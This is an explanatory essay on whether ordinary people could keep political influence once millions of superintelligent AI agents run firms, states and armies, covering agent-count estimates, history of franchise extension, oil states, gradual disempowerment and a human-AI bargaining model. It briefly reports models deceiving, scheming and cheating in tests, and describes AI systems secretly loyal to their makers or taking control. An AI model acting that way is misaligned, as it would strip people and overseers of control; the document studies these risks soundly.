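# Could humans still shape politics in a world with millions of superintelligent agents?

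## What the question asks

A superintelligent agent is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work and acts on its own over long tasks. Several companies hope to build such agents, and a company that succeeded could run a great many at once. Writers on AI governance, the study of who should control AI and under what rules, disagree about how this would affect ordinary people's political influence. Political influence here means the ability to change what a government or other ruling body does. Some writers expect rulers and firms to stop needing ordinary people. Others argue that trade, law, elections or widely distributed AI systems would protect ordinary people.

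Suppose AI agents do most of the work in a country's firms, ministries, police and army. Citizens receive an income from the state and vote every four years. At one election they choose a party that has promised to tax data centres heavily. Today, carrying out that promise would take many people, including clerks to draft the law, inspectors to collect the tax and police officers to act against an owner who refuses to pay. In this country, agents do all of that work. If they follow the law, the vote changes about as much as a vote does now. If they follow the company that trained them, or a president who doesn't want to leave office, the vote changes only what that company or president permits. The agents might also follow goals of their own. Even if every agent is obedient, the new government might drop the tax because the data centres supply most of its revenue and a neighbouring country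 has offered to host them.

In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar thinks that elections might continue under such conditions but matter little. Technology could change too fast for the electoral cycle to keep up, and lobbying and misinformation could distort the vote further.

### Where "millions" comes from

Nobody can copy a skilled worker, but a company can copy a model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and any sufficient set of chips that loads the file can run it. The number of copies is therefore a division:

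N = C / c

Here N is the number of agents running at once, C is the computing power available for running models, and c is the computing power one agent needs. Each agent in this count is a running session, which isn't equivalent to a human worker because agents work through the night and may think faster than people. Analysts therefore often convert N into the number of people who would do the same amount of work.

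Early estimates based C on the computing power used for training. Training a large model requires far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough chips to run many copies. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reasoned in 2022 that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more cautious figure of millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats that definition and asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses. The *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the 2025 scenario AI 2027, projected that by the end of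 2027 a leading company would be able to run about one million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

These figures rest on guesses about future systems. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, worked from a real company and a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5. They measured work in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. For the supply of tokens they used press reports on OpenAI's chips and, as a cross-check, counts of ChatGPT messages. To decide how many tokens make up a human working day, they looked at the speed of human thought and at software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed with human programmers. The steps, as Epoch AI, the research institute where the three work, published them, are these:

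| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models | about 480,000, counted in Nvidia H100s | reports of some 1.1 million in total, 44% of them for running models |
| Operations per day | about 10^25 | chips at 5–30% of their peak speed |
| Operations per token | 100–600 billion | an estimated 50–300 billion active parameters, two operations each |
| Tokens per day, from chips | 10–100 trillion | the two rows above |
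| Tokens per day, from usage | about 20 trillion | 4 billion messages of 4,000 tokens, plus a quarter for business customers |
| Tokens in a human day, from thought | about 240,000 | 380 words a minute for eight hours |
| Tokens in a human day, from tasks | 0.8–8 million | 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a one-hour task |

At a middle value of 19 trillion tokens a day, the estimate based on the speed of thought is 80 million digital workers, and the estimate based on timed tasks is 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate is about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the same chips' computing power by a guess at the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers. So most of the spread comes from what counts as one worker's worth of thinking. Denain and his colleagues also warn that 7 million digital workers are not equivalent to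 7 million jobs, because GPT-5 could do only some of the tasks in a job.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which covers the whole world's hardware. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, since this component limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts the memory into a number of chips and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can serve. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on today's most capable models. Working without pause, they would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

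No single company would control that total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. With the same share of the 2027 hardware, they could run roughly 7 to 50 million agents between them, and fewer after setting aside chips for training.

Limited memory could be one constraint on the number of agents. An agent on a long task keeps rereading earlier text, which the chips have to hold in memory. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, stored text made up more than 85% of the tokens that agents used, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028. Because agents depend on memory, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips by their memory and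 the links between chips as well as by raw speed. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that measure, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But when Epoch AI checked the measure with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the predicted throughput, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

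Energy is another constraint. In January 2026 the world's AI chips already needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Li and Bye add that slow data centre construction could delay the use of chips that have already shipped.

Cost may matter more than either. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at present prices, AI companies would have to take in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently. Unless prices fall, many of the possible agents will never run. Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold each year since 2023.

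"Millions" is therefore a low estimate of how many agents the hardware could run, though the number that companies now run may be different. It is much less certain that the agents would be superintelligent, because Li and Bye count copies of today's models, and a more capable model may need more computing power per copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year at a fixed level of capability, tenfold from more efficient models and 2.5-fold from additional chips. A developer could instead use those gains to run fewer, smarter agents. Output also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of agents, since somebody has to divide a large task, coordinate the parts and combine the results.

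### Influence and welfare

A person can have an income, a home and good medical care without having any political influence. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two senses of power. *Power over* others is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes obtaining food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worth doing. If the agents in the imagined country obey only the president, the state may pay its citizens generously enough to give them ample power to live well, but they have no power over those who govern. They cannot change the country's schools or stop its wars if they come to dislike them.

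Political influence is the power of the governed over those who govern, and people mostly exercise it together. Bales uses a related term, disenfranchisement, for humans losing their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. His notion of human influence is too broad for the question here, because it includes even the whims of a single human dictator. Under such a dictator, humanity would not be disenfranchised in his sense, but nearly everybody would be politically powerless. A narrower test is whether ordinary people, acting together, could get a decision reversed when their rulers would rather keep it.

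Bales, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, holds that someone can have power over others without using it. A kind ruler who could ignore the whole population still has power over it, and the population's welfare depends on the ruler staying kind. Some people might accept this arrangement, and Bales deliberately leaves open whether every form of disempowerment is bad. Still, even if humans would be rich in a world of superintelligent agents, it doesn't follow that they could change anything in it.

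### Leverage and the disagreement point

Leverage is what one party can withhold from another, or the losses it can impose on it. Suppose a bus company and its drivers together earn 100 a day when the buses run. If they cannot agree on pay, the drivers strike, the company earns nothing, and the drivers live on 10 a day from a strike fund. What each party is left with if bargaining fails is called the disagreement point. An agreement is worth 90 a day more than a strike, and the drivers can claim a good part of that because the company gets none of it without them.

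Then the company buys driverless buses that could earn 80 a day without the drivers. The drivers keep their union, their strike fund and their legal right to strike. But the company's share of the disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal, has risen from 0 to 80, and only 10 a day remains to bargain over. The most the drivers can hope for has fallen from 100 a day to 20, because the company would refuse any deal that left it with less than 80.

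Citizens have leverage over governments in a similar way. Hadshar points out that healthy, contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so a government has selfish reasons to look after them. Large projects have also needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and its leaders had to persuade those people, or at least avoid repelling them. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and agents did most of the work, a government would lose very little if citizens stopped working. A formal bargaining model expresses this as the fraction of its full output that the AI population could produce without human cooperation, which corresponds to the driverless buses in the example.

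People can have influence without leverage. A ruler may listen to them out of conviction, and engineers may build agents that obey courts and election results even if no one could punish disobedience. Much of the dispute is about whether institutions would keep working after people lost the leverage that supports them.

### Three ways of losing influence

Bales, Amodei, and MacAskill and Moorhouse all distinguish dangers from AI systems themselves, dangers from people who command them, and dangers that nobody intends. These writers draw on the same debate, so their agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete. The distinction is still useful because evidence about one kind of danger is often irrelevant to another.

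AI systems with goals of their own might take control. How likely this is depends on alignment, which here means how much weight a system's goals give to humanity's interests. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, for which the case is speculative. Amodei also rejects the claim that training must produce a drive for power, but he considers the danger real because models have already deceived, schemed and cheated in tests. This risk is the main subject of the record of agents that have escaped human control and of the arguments about bargaining with AI systems, whether they would respect human property and whether they would restrain one another.

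Power concentration, in which a small group gains control of a state or an economy by commanding AI labour, can happen even if AI systems do what they are told. Hadshar describes military systems trained to obey a head of state over the law, and systems secretly loyal to the company that built them. She also lists forces that work against concentration, including commercial competition that puts equally capable AI in many hands. The danger of power concentration raises the question of how control of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, could become control of a country. The conflicts of 2026 between governments and AI companies provide evidence about this danger.

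People could also lose influence without anyone taking it from them. A firm might replace its staff with agents because its rivals have done so, a ministry might follow because the agents are cheaper, and the world might become too complex for people to understand or steer. This step-by-step replacement is usually called gradual disempowerment. The history of why governments came to need their citizens is most relevant to this scenario, but it also helps explain why a small group with enough agents might no longer need popular support.

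A safeguard against one of these dangers can make another worse. Agents that carry out every order from their owner are unlikely to revolt, but they also give the owner a workforce that never refuses. Spreading control of capable AI among many people, firms or states makes it harder for a small group to dominate, but it also adds competitors, each with a reason to replace people before the others do.

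## Why governments have needed their citizens: the evidence from history

For most of recorded history, ordinary people had no say in who ruled them. Voting by large parts of the population spread only in the last two hundred years. According to one group of explanations, rulers shared power because they needed the people they ruled. Most predictions that superintelligent agents would end ordinary people's political influence start from this argument.

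A government needs money, soldiers, skilled workers and officials, and it needs the population not to revolt. Each need gives people leverage. Rulers can use force, but force is expensive and the people ordered to use it may refuse. Rulers have therefore often offered people benefits such as schools, legal rights or the vote in return for cooperation. AI could give governments another way to meet each of these needs.

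| What a government has needed | How people could withhold it | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Evading taxes, working less, emigrating | Firms run by agents supply most of the revenue |
| Soldiers | Avoiding the draft, deserting | Autonomous weapons do most of the fighting |
| Skilled workers | Striking, emigrating | Agents do the work |
| Officials and police | Refusing orders, leaking, working slowly | Agents carry out the orders |
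| A population that does not revolt | Protests, riots, revolution | Surveillance and automated police stop unrest early |

If all of this happened, a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. But the argument also depends on two assumptions, that a main reason rulers shared power was that they needed their citizens, and that they would take this power back, or let it lapse, once they no longer did. Researchers have much more evidence about how people gained influence than about what happens to it when rulers stop needing them.

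### Revolt and the vote

An elite that controls a state has a reason to refuse elections, since poorer voters are likely to tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise?*, argue that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because they feared revolution. Elites could have offered the crowd money instead, but they could also have stopped paying once the crowd went home. Voting rights are harder to withdraw, and they let poorer citizens influence taxes in later years, when they may be too disorganised to threaten a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore treat the vote as a commitment to future redistribution.

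Suppose the poor can organise a revolt in one year out of ten, and the elite can pay them at most 10 units in such a year, which averages 1 unit a year over the long run. If a revolution would bring the poor 4 units a year after its costs, they will revolt unless the elite offers something better, such as a vote worth 5. If the poor can instead revolt every other year, the elite can pay them 10 units each time, which averages 5 a year, and keep its monopoly on power. So in this model a threat that comes rarely can do more for democracy than one that is nearly always present. If AI-run police could defeat any uprising, the gain from revolution would fall to zero and the elite would have no reason to offer money or votes.

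Some of the history fits the idea that governments grant democratic reforms to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 electoral reform, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015).

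Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory more systematically in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, using two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, because a government's own decisions about reform may cause or calm unrest at home. They found strong support for the theory, but a revolution next door can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, which weakens the test.

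Von Knebel (2026) is more sceptical in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy. He points out that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. He concludes that elites' fear for their own safety was probably not the main cause of modern democracy. However, gun ownership is a weak measure of that fear. The governments of 1848 feared crowds in their capitals and soldiers who might join them.

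Soldiers and police can stop leaders by refusing orders, even when they don't rebel. In August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. If agents staffed the security forces, whether they refused such orders would depend on how developers had trained them.

### Soldiers, workers and supporters

Rulers have also offered political rights in return for military service. Von Knebel reports that most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars, and that leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights to the men they recruited. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni offer one explanation, similar to Acemoglu and Robinson's. They argue that a soldier asked to risk his life wants more than a promise of later benefits, and that the vote makes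 the promise believable. Governments also raise taxes to fight wars, and taxpayers have demanded a say in return. The timing alone proves little, because wars bring down governments and change societies in many other ways. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform, but stronger evidence that the threat of revolution did.

In 2014, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage used data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to show that the number of soldiers a state could use depended on technology. Railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying them. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made such armies less useful.

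The end of conscription counts against a simple version of the dependence argument. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France in 2001, and none of them took away the vote as a result. So political rights can survive the loss of one need that helped produce them. But those governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so this is only a partial test of the argument.

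Industry gave governments another reason to invest in people. Factories needed workers who could read and calculate, which made public schooling attractive to people who might otherwise have opposed paying for it. Von Knebel doubts that individual factory owners reasoned this way, because a school takes decades to pay off and most of the benefit goes to other firms. A state can plan further ahead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

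But a ruler can need people's work without giving them any influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no political rights. People's influence depends on whether they can refuse to cooperate without suffering more than they can bear, and whether the ruler can replace those who refuse.

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains more exactly whose support counts. The selectorate is everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader with $1 billion to spend on supporters could give 100 generals and ministers $10 million each. The same money would give a million voters only $1,000 each, and the leader would probably please them more with schools and hospitals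 that all of them can use. Leaders therefore tend to provide public goods when their coalition is large and private rewards when it is small. Members of a small coalition are also loyal if the selectorate is large, because a new leader could easily replace them.

In these terms, AI could shrink the winning coalition while leaving the selectorate unchanged. Everybody might still vote, but the leader would need support only from the people who control the agents that count votes, collect taxes and command weapons.

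### Oil states

Oil is the closest existing test of what happens when a government needs its people less. A few specialists, many of them foreign, can produce most of a state's revenue. The government can then keep taxes low, hand out public jobs and pay for a large police force. Political scientists call a state that lives on such income a rentier state.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared the democracy scores of 113 states from 1971 to 1997 with the size of their oil exports relative to their economies, controlling for income and other differences. States that exported more oil were less democratic, inside and outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found at least tentative support for three explanations: oil governments buy off opposition with low taxes and patronage, they spend more on security forces,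 and oil wealth grows without the social changes that usually come with economic development.

Comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in far more than its oil, and some of those differences may explain both its government and its reliance on oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by using data going back to 1800 to test whether each country became more autocratic as its reliance on oil and minerals grew. They also compared resource-rich countries with estimates of how they would have developed without the resources. They found no link between growing reliance and autocracy, and in many of their calculations resources were associated with slightly more democracy.

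Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined these data in 2014. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a clear harmful effect since about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments in many developing countries took control of the industry and began to receive the money. This fits the dependence argument well, because oil should free a ruler from taxpayers only when the ruler gets the revenue. But Andersen and Ross already knew the results they were re-analysing, so their dividing line is less convincing than a prediction made beforehand.

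Even on their reading, oil mainly prevents autocracies from becoming democracies. For the United States and Europe, it matters more whether oil can ruin an established democracy. Von Knebel cites research finding that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. He also gives a different reason for the pattern. An oil field can't move abroad, so its owners have more to fear from voters who want to tax it than the owners of mobile capital do. If this explanation is right, the risk AI poses to established democracies depends heavily on whether the owners of AI systems could move their operations to another country.

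Norway shows that a democracy can become rich from oil without losing its institutions. It had an elected parliament from 1814 and universal suffrage from 1913, long before oil companies found its first large field in 1969. The state taxes oil profits heavily, saves the money in a public fund and spends a small part of the fund each year. But the state has continued to need its citizens, because most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and their taxes still pay for most public spending.

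The Gulf monarchies are closer to what worries writers on AI, a government that does not need its citizens. Many Saudi citizens have public jobs and receive free health care, but they cannot vote their government out. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending and sent troops to help Bahrain's rulers suppress protests. The government did not need its citizens' taxes but still feared their anger, and it responded with payments it could later withdraw. Taxes and representation also do not always go together. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without creating an elected legislature. Kuwait has had an elected parliament with real powers for much of the time since the 1960s, despite its oil wealth, but the emir dissolved it in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution.

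Foreign workers make up most of the workforce in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose economies would stop without them. Yet they have almost no political influence, because the state can deport anyone who organises and recruit a replacement. Work gives people leverage only while they are hard to replace. The same result holds in the formal models of bargaining between humans and AI in the next section.

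### From oil to AI

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to automation. He argues that industrialisation made elites more willing to accept democracy. In a farming society, the elite's wealth is land, which a government can easily divide among the poor. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial owners also benefit from educated workers, so some of the spending that voters demand is useful to them. Refusing reform is also more dangerous for them, because workers live close together in cities, serve in large armies and can interrupt long supply chains.

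Automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and automated police might make protest much less threatening. Most people might live on welfare payments, while a few would own nearly everything. Voters would then have more reason to demand radical redistribution, and schools and freedoms for ordinary people would no longer add to economic growth. Garfinkel compares the present, between industrialisation and widespread automation, to a valley where conditions happen to suit democracy.

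Garfinkel also makes a simpler argument from the long record. States have existed for about five thousand years, nearly all of them dictatorships, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Other trends of that length have reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece. He therefore gave odds of roughly four in five that a substantially smaller share of people would live under democracy in a thousand years, if people and states still exist. Readers objected that he had not counted how often such trends reverse rather than last, and he has said that nobody should take the figure too seriously. The forecast is also of little use for predicting the next twenty years.

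*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the "resource curse" of oil states. It argues that states and companies with AI that can replace human labour will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, as oil states have. Companies would stop training young workers, and states would have less reason to pay for their education. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen. Drago and Laine recommend building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and spreading it widely. This would protect people's influence by keeping them useful, but it requires companies to turn down cheaper labour or governments to make them do so.

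The comparison with oil could understate or overstate the effect of AI. Oil replaces taxpayers but not soldiers, judges or clerks. AI might replace all of these, so its effect could be much larger than the one Ross measured. It could also be smaller, because oil money often reached states that were already autocratic, while some of the states that lead in AI have old constitutions and independent courts. No state has ever governed without human officials and soldiers, so no data set covers such a case. Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao warn in *Why Democracies Survive* that historical analogies can mislead, since the most famous collapses of democracy, in Italy and Germany, were exceptional. The same caution applies to Norway and Saudi Arabia, which writers choose because they are extreme. Such cases can make it plausible that a government becomes less responsive as it needs people less, but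 we can't infer from them how large the change would be in a government that needed nobody, or how likely democracies are to reach that point.

### The state in *Gradual Disempowerment*

The chapter on the state by Kulveit and colleagues applies this argument to AI in the most detail. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because of open pressure from elections and public consultations, and partly because of a less visible pressure, their dependence on people's work and willing compliance. Governments could not even collect taxes if most people paid only when forced. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no state has ever worked without it.

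They go through three contributions that citizens make to the state, beginning with tax revenue. If AI systems produce most of the output, the money comes from the profits of AI firms instead of wages, which weakens the government's selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the economy:

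maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 1, the maximum revenue falls from 37.5% of the economy to about 9% as α rises from 40% to 90%. The government could avoid bankruptcy by replacing this revenue with other taxes, but it would come to depend on whoever owns the AI systems.

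Human soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. The government can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits them from, because those groups might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might allow a government to predict and prevent protests.

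The legal system depends on people because officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply a rule. If AI systems drafted, interpreted and enforced the law, this human judgement would disappear. The law could also become so complex that citizens would need an AI system to use the law, or even to find out what it requires.

Governments would still have good reasons to replace human soldiers and administrators with AI systems. The systems may cost less, and a state that kept humans in these jobs might fall behind its rivals. If a government can control the systems, they also won't take bribes, build factions or object on grounds of conscience, which would especially appeal to rulers who fear their own officials.

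Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a worse one. Under relative disempowerment, public services improve, crime falls and elections continue. Politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. An oversight board still meets, but it relies on other AI systems to understand the ones it oversees. Citizens live well but can change little, and the government would lose less by cutting back their rights. Under absolute disempowerment, the state works to preserve itself, treats human decisions as a source of error or a security risk, and leaves citizens struggling to keep basic freedoms.

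On this account, generous welfare payments would not solve the political problem and could make it worse. Today the state gets part of its revenue by taxing its citizens' earnings. If it instead taxed AI firms and paid every citizen an income, it would have leverage over its citizens, because they would depend on it and it would no longer depend on them.

People without jobs would also have more time to protest, and AI assistants to help them organise. Rob Wiblin raised this apparent contradiction with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in August 2025. Duvenaud replied that governments can tolerate disruptive protest today because most people are busy. He expects that if 30 or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, a state allowing the same freedom would collapse, so governments would restrict it. Governments would also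 lose less by restricting it, because they would no longer need people to travel freely to work. This is speculation, and some evidence points the other way. A classic study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed around 1930, found that unemployed people withdrew from political life. If people without jobs did the same in future, governments would have less need to repress them, but they would hardly gain influence.

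The chapter describes a chain of plausible mechanisms but does not estimate how strong each is or how fast it would work. Its short passage on rentier states does not address Ross's dispute with Haber and Menaldo.

### Pensioners, constitutions and kings

Retired people are a counterexample. They don't work for pay or fight in wars, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet politicians compete for their support, largely because they vote. Since the early 2010s, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, and they have nearly always kept the promise.

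Votes can clearly give people influence even if they have little else to withhold. But pensioners vote in a state that depends on other people. Working-age clerks pay out the pensions and working-age judges hear the complaints, and both have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If everyone were in the position of a pensioner, nobody in the government's offices would need to share the voters' interests. One of the paper's authors gave another reply in the discussion of Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of critical notes. He wrote that old people's influence mostly declines well before they die, as they leave work and lose contact with the places where others make decisions. This is true of many individuals, but it doesn't explain the success of pensioners as a group.

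Constitutions and habits may also outlast the conditions that produced them, as political rights outlasted conscription. Officials who have spent their careers obeying courts do not stop obeying them when the tax base changes, and developers could train agents to obey courts too. However, Von Knebel cites a study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they start sliding towards autocracy. Economic development makes such a slide less likely to start, but does not help to stop it.

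A constitution can also remain in place after the power it describes has disappeared. Kulveit gives the example of the British customs service. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects duties in the king's name, but the king has practically no say in what it charges or where the money goes. Voters could similarly keep all their formal rights but have practically no say in what the government does.

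A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way with those examples in mind. This weakens the comparison as a picture of gradual loss, since kings gave up much of their power because of force or the fear of it. It does not undermine Kulveit's narrower point that formal authority can last for centuries without real influence.

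### Would the rulers lose power too?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts much of the argument about ordinary citizens. He agrees that states would lose an incentive to look after people whose labour has no value, and that power could pass to a relatively small number of owners, executives and officials. But he doubts that this small group would lose power as well, unless the AI systems are misaligned with the people in charge of them.

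Davidson's argument depends on how few people would have to reach an agreement. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If those people had truthful superintelligent advisers, the advisers would warn them that they were about to lose their power through competition. A group this small could negotiate a way out, especially because its members would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke an agreement. In notes he describes as very rough, Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

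Kulveit replied that Davidson takes formal power too seriously, because the head of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. He asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the state as an institution, the officials at the top would just approve decisions the systems had already made. If they served the president personally, a republic would have turned into a dictatorship, and citizens and other parts of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people.

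Another of the paper's authors thought that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which control would pass to their AI systems. Each leader who accepted would pressure the others to do the same, because anyone who refused might lose the competition before the century ended. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

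Neither side has historical evidence for its view of the rulers, because no ruler has yet governed through superintelligent agents. Both think that ordinary people could lose their political influence even if AI systems did what their operators wanted. They differ about who would hold power afterwards, which affects the remedy. On Davidson's view, the main task is to prevent a small group from taking or inheriting control, including through the AI-assisted seizures of power discussed later. If Kulveit is right, restraining that group would not be enough, because the institutions themselves would stop responding to people.

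Davidson suggests that giving every citizen an AI system to represent their political interests could solve many of the problems of oversight. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates of this kind. A delegate could help people understand a complicated law, notice when it harms them and organise against it. But the delegate would give them leverage only if the government still needed something they could withhold.

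## A bargaining model of humans and more capable AI

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a mathematical model of bargaining to test a common hope, that humans and advanced AI will go on needing each other and so both will go on gaining from cooperation. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Mohseni argues that exchange can protect humans only while they have leverage over AI, and that after that their welfare depends on the AI's alignment with humans as a whole.

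Bargaining theory predicts only that each party will get at least its disagreement point, such as the strike fund in the example of the bus drivers. A party can therefore accept a deal and still be worse off than if the other party had never appeared. A shopkeeper who pays protection money to a gang is better off than if the gang burned the shop down, but worse off than if the gang had never come to town. Humans might similarly accept a peaceful agreement with AI that leaves them poorer than they were before AI existed.

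### The parts of the model

The two parties are the human population and the AI population, which divide one unit of resources such as land, energy and materials. The model requires only that they can want different things, that each can affect the other, and that the division depends on their disagreement points, so they don't have to negotiate in words. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is whoever commands it, and alignment measures how much those people care about everybody else. The model therefore applies to power concentration as well as to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

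| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Share of resources that humans receive; the AI keeps 1 − x |
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands, with 1 as the level before AI |
| κ (kappa) | Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources |
| θ (theta) | Independence: the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without humans |
| x̄ | Share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure |
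| x_h | Share at which humans are exactly as well off as before AI |
| α (alpha) | Alignment, from 0 (no care for humans) to 1 (care for nothing else) |
| δ (delta) | Fraction of their welfare before AI that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ (gamma) | Fraction of its full output that the AI loses to human resistance if bargaining fails |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from advantages such as patience and speed |

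Human welfare, u_H, rises with the share of resources, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. In his calculations Mohseni uses

u_H = 1 − e^(−s·x)

where e is about 2.718. Before AI, humans had all the resources (x = 1) at ordinary productivity (s = 1), which gives a welfare of about 0.63. This is the baseline, b_H. If AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, humans can reach the baseline with a share of only x_h = 1/s.

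The AI's output, meaning how much of its own goal it achieves, is κ(1 − x) as long as humans receive at least x̄. If they receive less, the AI loses the benefit of their work and its output falls to θκ(1 − x). Its payoff, u_A, is a weighted average of its output and human welfare:

u_A = (1 − α) × output + α × u_H

If bargaining fails, humans have d_H = (1 − δ)·b_H. The AI has d_A, which is its payoff with all the resources and no human help, minus the damage γκ. These are the two disagreement points. The model then selects the share x that maximises

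(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p

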